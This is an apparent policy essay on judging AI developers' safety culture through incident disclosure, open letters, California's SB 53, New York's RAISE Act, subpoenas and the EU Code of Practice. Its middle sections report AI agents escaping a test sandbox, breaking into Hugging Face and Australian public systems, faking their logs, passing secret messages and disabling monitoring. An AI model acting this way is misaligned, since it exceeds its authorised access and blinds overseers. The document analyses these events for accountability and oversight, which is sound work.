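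Real departures are not independent, because colleagues follow a popular manager to a new company, a rival hires several people at once, or shares vest for a whole group on the same date. Large clusters are therefore more common than the calculation suggests, even in teams where nobody has a complaint about safety. Outsiders also seldom know how big a team is or how many people usually leave it. A developer could fix this by publishing the yearly turnover of its safety teams alongside that of the whole company. Until one does, accounts from a few former employees who separately describe the same decision are better evidence than many unexplained exits.

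### When the boss signs the letter too

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all withheld their names.

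The anonymous signatures may be the most informative part of the letter. Four people wanted the freedom to criticise their employer and apparently thought it unsafe to ask for it openly. Readers could not have learned this from a company's written policy on speaking up. But they had to trust the organisers that the anonymous signatories existed and worked where the letter said they did.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatories at launch and 1,386 later. According to insider.gr, they included Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and warned that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone.

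An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has signed. The second letter had about a hundred times as many signatories as the first, but outsiders can learn less from it about whether staff feel free to disagree. At a company whose leaders have all signed, refusing might take more nerve than signing, and nobody publishes a list of those who refused.

The 2026 letter is useful for judging the leaders, who conceded publicly that competitive pressure can stop their companies from slowing down when safety calls for it. The admission is unflattering, and people can compare it with what the same executives do later. A letter would be better evidence of dissent if current employees signed it by name and asked for something their employer had refused.

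### Three dates for every incident

How long a developer takes to disclose an incident after discovering it is a better indicator of safety culture than how long it takes to discover it. The time to discovery depends largely on how well the developer monitors its models. How soon it then tells the people affected or the public depends more on its priorities, because somebody at the company already knows about the incident and has to decide what to do.

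Outsiders can check some of these dates more easily than others. If an AI model enters another organisation's systems, that organisation may find the intrusion in its own logs, and it knows when the developer got in touch. The date of discovery usually comes from the developer alone. A developer can make its response look faster by counting from the day it understood the problem rather than the day someone first noticed something odd.

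### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an environment where they were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, reporting in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out and that the company did not know which model the agent used.

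The dates below come mainly from that notice and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account of the June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet when they should not |
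| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
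| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the signs it missed |

OpenAI went public only one day after linking its models to the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already published its notice and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so someone else might have identified the models if OpenAI had stayed silent. Quick disclosure is much stronger evidence of a company's priorities when nobody else knows about the incident.

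The discovery was less impressive, because the intrusion began eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to it, and the victim had detected it first. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had found the activity. This fits the later timeline but omits how OpenAI realised it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), it did so when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they had been revoked already. His account, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

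OpenAI's announcement also contained nothing about the signs in May and June. In late May, eight weeks before the announcement, a team had noticed the kind of conduct by the agents that later led to the intrusion. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' unauthorised communication or understand its significance.

This is unusually detailed information about the inside of a developer. One team saw something worrying, but the people who needed to know did not find out in time. A nuclear inspector from the NRC would want to know whether the team reported it, to whom, and what answer it got. The inspector would also want to know the reason for the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff may have seen dozens of similar alerts that were harmless, or they may have felt they had no authority to halt an important test. The second would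 be much more worrying, but the dates are consistent with both. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of most of this. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June came before that period.

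### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its earlier training and evaluation records for other organisations its models had affected. It found four Australian public bodies, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported. The most serious case involved a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that its model reached anyone's medical records.

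OpenAI set out its version in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives the exact dates of the access and the notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI model accesses non-public Medicare statistics |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the access during its review |
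| 10 September | OpenAI tells the government, by e-mail to a publicly available address |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breaches |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and nearly four more to tell the government. Nobody else knew of the breach, so OpenAI faced no outside pressure to disclose it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. The company therefore deserves more credit for volunteering the information than it did in July, when the victim had already gone public, but less for speed, since in July it admitted responsibility in one day. Two cases are too few to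 establish a habit, but the difference is what one would expect if outside pressure determines how quickly OpenAI discloses incidents.

Kwon gave the hearing another explanation. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures. If this is right, staff need not have been hiding anything, because they took it for granted that a model inside a government's computer system was a matter for engineers. Schein would call this a shared assumption, and the public learned of it only because a parliamentary committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers.

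OpenAI says it now notifies the people affected even when it does not fully understand what happened. Kwon told the committee that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors its models in real time during tests. The state government knows when it received the alert and could contradict him if he was wrong. The alert is an encouraging sign, though OpenAI sent it about a week before it had to appear before the committee. Several further prompt notices after the inquiry has ended would be more convincing.

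### Why the more open developer can look worse

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Axios notes that Meta also reported a case in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted its rivals to look harder for such incidents, or to publish what they already knew.

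Ranking developers by counting these incidents can mislead, because the number the public hears about is the number that occur multiplied by the share the developer finds and the share of those it discloses. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, finds eight and discloses all eight, while another has twenty, finds five and discloses one. The public hears about eight incidents at the first developer and one at the second, although the second had twice as many.

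Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. Axios based its critical story about missed warnings on a report that OpenAI itself had published. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A lawyer at a rival company could easily conclude that it is safer not to investigate too closely.

The first reports of an incident may also be incomplete. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, and only a small number of cases in which models had used other people's accounts. It found the Australian cases about two weeks later. By the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age. The rising number could mean that more went wrong than the company first thought, that it searched more thoroughly, or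 both.

Outsiders can interpret incident counts better if developers also publish how extensively they searched. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia, KBC reported. OpenAI says its review goes back to November 2025. Outsiders cannot verify how well either company searched, but a report of no incidents after a search of that size is more informative than no report from a company that may never have looked.

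A model that escapes from a test has still got past safeguards the developer was relying on, so none of this excuses the incidents. But comparing one developer's delays over time is fairer than comparing different developers' totals.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Pausing work costs a developer time and money, so a pause is stronger evidence of its priorities than a promise to pause. OpenAI has retreated from such promises, yet it stopped work more than once in 2026:

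- In August, it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- In September, it paused further work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
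- It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders can see whether GPT-6.1 Astra is on sale, but not whether it was otherwise ready or whether the safety tests were the real reason for holding it back. A training pause is even harder for the public to observe. But falsely claiming one would be risky for the company, because many employees would know the pause was invented and state investigators might later ask for the records.

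The pauses in August and September also followed incidents that had brought OpenAI bad publicity and legal trouble, so a company that cared mainly about lawsuits might have done the same. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is uncertain because OpenAI had started to release its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell.

Even so, the shelved model is the most informative of these cases. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up a launch date because of a bad result in its own tests. Outsiders seldom see how a developer responds to a bad result, because a developer that ignores one has no reason to say so. If OpenAI eventually releases the model, its system card should show whether the company repeated those tests and how the results changed.

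## What do SB 53 and other US laws reveal, and to whom?

OpenAI chose whether and when to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. American states have begun to take some of these choices away from developers. California went first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check those disclosures. So far, SB 53 has done much more for disclosure than for checking.

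### Who has to disclose what

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties that could reveal the most about safety culture apply only to large developers.

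| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | At all times; the developer reviews it at least once a year |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Large developers | Public | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Basic transparency report: release date, intended uses, restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed |
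| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | Public | In the same transparency report |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
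| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Concerns that safety staff raise through an anonymous internal channel, and the company's response | Large developers | The person who raised the concern; officers and directors | Monthly updates to that person; quarterly to officers and directors |
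| Anonymised, aggregated report on incidents | OES | Legislature and Governor | Every year from 1 January 2027 |

Much of the table depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. A developer can therefore be careless about smaller harms without having to report them to the state.

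Outsiders cannot easily verify which companies are covered, because a developer's own records are the best evidence of how much computing power it used. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by the start of 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

### What the public gains

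SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the risks of models used only inside the company, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the rules. But a California Assembly committee pointed out in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

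Before 2026, publishing a framework was voluntary, so it was some evidence of a developer's priorities. Now it shows little beyond compliance with the law, at least for large developers subject to California law. Outsiders have to look at what a company promises beyond the legal minimum.

The same applies to system cards, which a developer can use to meet the requirement to publish a transparency report. A large developer that released a frontier model without any safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be breaking the law. But the developer only has to disclose the "extent" to which outside evaluators were involved, and can leave out who they were, what access they had and how long they spent on the model.

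The duty to justify changes also affects how much credit a developer deserves for explaining them. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so it could not lawfully have stayed silent. Its long explanation was still more than the law required, because the Legislature set no standard for a good justification. Another company could lawfully publish a one-paragraph justification, and outsiders would learn something from how short it was.

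SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Keeping the promises in these documents used to be voluntary, but breaking one can now lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to remove firm promises. A developer that replaces "will" with "may" has to publish one justification, while one that keeps "will" risks a penalty every time its staff fall short. If frameworks become vaguer over the next few years, that would not necessarily mean the companies have become more careless.

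### What stays with the state

Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks go to OES, and both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The Legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed, because a description of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat it. Developers may also write more candidly if they know that the press will not read the reports. But the exemption has no end date, so a report stays secret even years after the developer fixes the flaw. OES or the Attorney General can share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

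OES learns more than the public but can verify little of it. It gets a company's summary of its own risk assessment, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment, visit the company or interview the staff. An NRC inspector at a nuclear plant can do all three. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law as a whole has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

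OES has one source that developers don't control. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same online portal as developers, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If an AI model broke into a company's systems, that company could file its own report, and officials could compare it with the developer's. OES must review the reports that developers send, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

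Public documents can also be incomplete, because a developer may redact its framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing. It must also keep the original for five years. This rule may be more useful, because an investigator who later obtains the original can check whether the company removed information for a permitted reason or to avoid embarrassment.

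The annual OES report will be the public's main source on incidents if the Legislature or the Governor releases it, but it will not name companies. If it recorded three incidents in a year when six developers were covered, a reader could not tell whether one company had all three or three companies had one each. Only the first would suggest a problem with a particular company's culture. A total of zero would be easier to interpret because, after the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026, it would mean either that the definition of an incident excludes such events or that developers are not reporting them.

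The state could also lose some of the incident reports it now receives. OES may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the substitute then complies with California's incident rules by following the federal one, which might not require it to tell California anything.

### When a false claim breaks the law

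SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

In principle, the ban makes a published claim more informative. Any developer can write that it tested a model thoroughly, but if lying is punished, the claim is more likely to come from a developer that did the tests. The size of this effect depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a false assurance would bring a company $5 million in business, and the Attorney General had a 10% chance of proving it false, the expected fine would be at most 0.10 × $1 million = $100,000, or one-fiftieth of the gain. For the smallest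 company that counts as a large developer, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The prospect of investigators reading internal messages, and of customers finding out, probably deters executives more than the fine does.

The ban also works much better on specific claims. A company's records would show whether "We ran this test for four weeks before launch" is true, but "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Claims with dates, numbers and named procedures therefore deserve more weight, and readers have reason to ask why a company that could have made such a claim chose a vaguer one.

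A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere assurance would therefore not be exempt if the executive had no basis for it. The exception is harder to apply when bad news doesn't reach a company's leaders, as OpenAI's account of its 5 July security incident suggests happened there. If one of the leaders handling that incident had announced the same week that the company's tests were under control, the statement might have been sincere. Whether it was reasonable would depend on whether the leaders should have known otherwise. To decide that, a court would have to examine how information moves inside the company, which is close to an inquiry into its safety culture.

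### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident?

The law met its first hard case within seven months. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, covered the exchange for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A developer has to report an event only if it fits one of four definitions:

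- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. The intrusion injured nobody.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the right kind of conduct, but the scale was far too small. They got into five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found no other customer-facing models or datasets affected.
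- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

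The deception definition is the only one that might have applied, because it requires no injury or damage. Falsifying a log deceives whoever relies on it, and according to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages inside OpenAI's systems.

The enacted text excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and the exclusion does not apply to the other three definitions. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED, reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which suggests a broader exclusion than the text contains. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off, not to learn whether they would deceive OpenAI. The company's lawyers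 could reply that asking a model to defeat security controls invites this sort of behaviour, but that reading stretches the law's wording.

The state has a better argument in the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the Legislature did not define. An official could reasonably conclude that access to five datasets is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Another could reasonably reply that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a company without being told to target it, that they had used a previously unknown flaw, and that the victim noticed before the developer did. But if a capable model's deception counts only when the model comes close to causing a disaster, the definition adds little to the one for catastrophic harm.

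The legislators at the hearing may not have known that the deception definition existed. Their background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left deception out. Snow spoke before METR published its findings on the agents in late August, but OES did not change its position afterward. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

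A report to OES would have added little in July, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after linking its models to the intrusion and two weeks before the report would have been due on 4 August. The narrow definitions matter more when a developer is slow to disclose. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to inform California around the end of August, before it told Australia. But a model that reads non-public statistics without injuring anyone probably does not meet the threshold either.

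A later disclosure comes closer to meeting the definition of deception. OpenAI said in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for evaluations would not apply, because internal deployment is not an evaluation. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not deceived anyone or that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the filing would be confidential.

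### The audits that California dropped

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required leading developers to have third parties audit their safety practices every year and to keep a way to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. KQED quotes his objection that a law aimed only at the most expensive, large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener left the audits out of SB 53. Newsom signed it, although it too covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53.

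Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it gave the state several ways to act. He and others called the veto a mistake. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and he was running for Congress at the time. In July he had told KQED he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

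Audits might not have stopped the agents, but they could have answered questions that remain open. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated. An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its own protocols would have had to ask why staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June. Without an audit requirement, the developer decides which questions an outside investigator may ask.

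OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents would include conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

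OpenAI's definition would clearly have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face, since it doesn't require deaths or billion-dollar losses. The definition would have been less useful for the warning signs in late May, before the agents broke in. Outsiders trying to assess safety culture would learn most from such early warnings, because the response to them shows whether staff speak up and managers listen.

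Critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity. The request came late in the legislative session, and a Business Insider writer observed that the company could advertise how good its models were at hacking while taking credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had tracked OpenAI's lobbying, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI loses little if the request fails, so applying the proposed rule to itself in the meantime would be better evidence of a change in priorities. The Next Web reports that the company had not said whether it would.

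### Enforcement, guidance and amendments since August

The legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the final day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but no amendment to SB 53 appears to have become law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers. Ongoing oversight could let officials check information that they now only receive, but the recommendations are not yet law.

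OES's reporting page links to the portal and the statute and gives some background, but it does not explain how OES interprets the four definitions. A developer that wants to know whether a falsified log is reportable has to guess, and a cautious developer may report events that a less cautious one would not. Published examples of reportable and non-reportable events would help developers and let outsiders interpret the annual totals. Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

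There is also no public sign that the state has imposed a penalty under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, and when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he used older laws. His two claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law, and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

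An unfair competition claim can concern misleading statements about ordinary security practices, and whoever brings it does not have to show that the statements related to deaths or damage on a catastrophic scale. SB 53 was written for disasters, but California has so far had a series of smaller failures that may be warnings of one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups it with SB 53 and bills in other states as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The public will therefore get much the same kind of document under the RAISE Act as under SB 53.

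State officials should learn of incidents sooner in New York than in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow determination delays the report. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer or the state considers an event too small to count, as California did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

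New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. This could matter more than the deadline, because financial regulators are used to questioning companies about their internal controls. Developers must register from November 2026, which gives the state a list of those that accept they are covered. SB 53 doesn't require registration. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones.

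It is too early to tell how the office will use its position. If its staff only collect and summarise documents, New York officials will know little more than California's do. If they question developers about what they submit, outsiders may get the first regular assessment of these companies by a public body.

### What a subpoena can add

Disclosure laws specify in advance what a company must reveal. An investigator with a subpoena can ask about something the company would prefer to leave out and follow up on the answer.

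The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about (27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%). Outsiders could not have calculated that share from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures without the figure from California's investigation.

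The 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the company may have held back others while it investigated them or notified the people affected. Outsiders would need to know how serious the undisclosed incidents were before treating the gap as evidence of secrecy.

The investigation has been less successful at getting records. On 30 September, Bonta served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a continuing inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson told the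 Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and made an extensive, transparent effort to understand its models' behaviour. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem every major developer had identified.

Bonta also blamed OpenAI's safety culture, calling the intrusion "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint's introduction bases this claim mainly on OpenAI's actions, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs of escape, and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but missed warnings can also come from confusion or poor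 tools, and Bonta is arguing one side of a case. Minutes, internal messages and testimony about who knew what in May and June would be much stronger evidence, and the lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce them. Some of this could become public if the case goes to trial, but a settlement might leave most of it sealed.

Other states can also demand information from developers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. OpenAI would find it harder to give a selective account if investigators in several states compared its answers.

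On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the FTC asks every company how many incidents it found and how hard it looked, it could compare developers fairly, which the public cannot do. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may have to wait for a lawsuit, a settlement or a report.

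A Senate inquiry is more likely to produce public evidence, because senators can question executives at open hearings. Senator Josh Hawley began one into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same month, Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A company can ignore a senator's letter but risks being held in contempt if it ignores a committee's subpoena.

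## What does the EU Code of Practice reveal, and to whom?

SB 53 never mentions safety culture, but companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to promoting a healthy one, which the Code calls "risk culture". A European regulator therefore has grounds to ask a developer about its culture. But while developers have to publish much of what California requires, most of what they produce under the Code goes only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

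### A voluntary code for binding duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for the large-scale harm such models could cause. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code and follow it can show that they comply with the Act with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that don't sign have the same duties and must show in some other way that they fulfil them.

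Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, concerns only developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would affect about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the full text.

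### Who has signed, and what a missing signature shows

In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list.

Anyone can check this list, but a signature is a poor guide to how a company handles safety. xAI and Mistral signed the chapter and got an F overall in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba did slightly better without signing. Some of the companies that didn't sign may not offer a model in the EU that the chapter covers. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so an objection to the copyright rules wouldn't explain why it didn't. It may have found the safety commitments too burdensome or legally risky, but a company could hold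 either view and still take safety seriously.

The Act itself contains no duty to promote a healthy risk culture, so a company that has not signed the Code can argue that it has met all its obligations without discussing risk culture.

### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure lists seven indicators, but only as examples, so a company that lacks a few hasn't necessarily broken its promise.

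| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Who could see it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Employees; the public, when leaders speak openly | Employees |
| Staff can question decisions about systemic risk | People involved in the decisions | The same people; the AI Office in part, if it obtains records of objections and replies |
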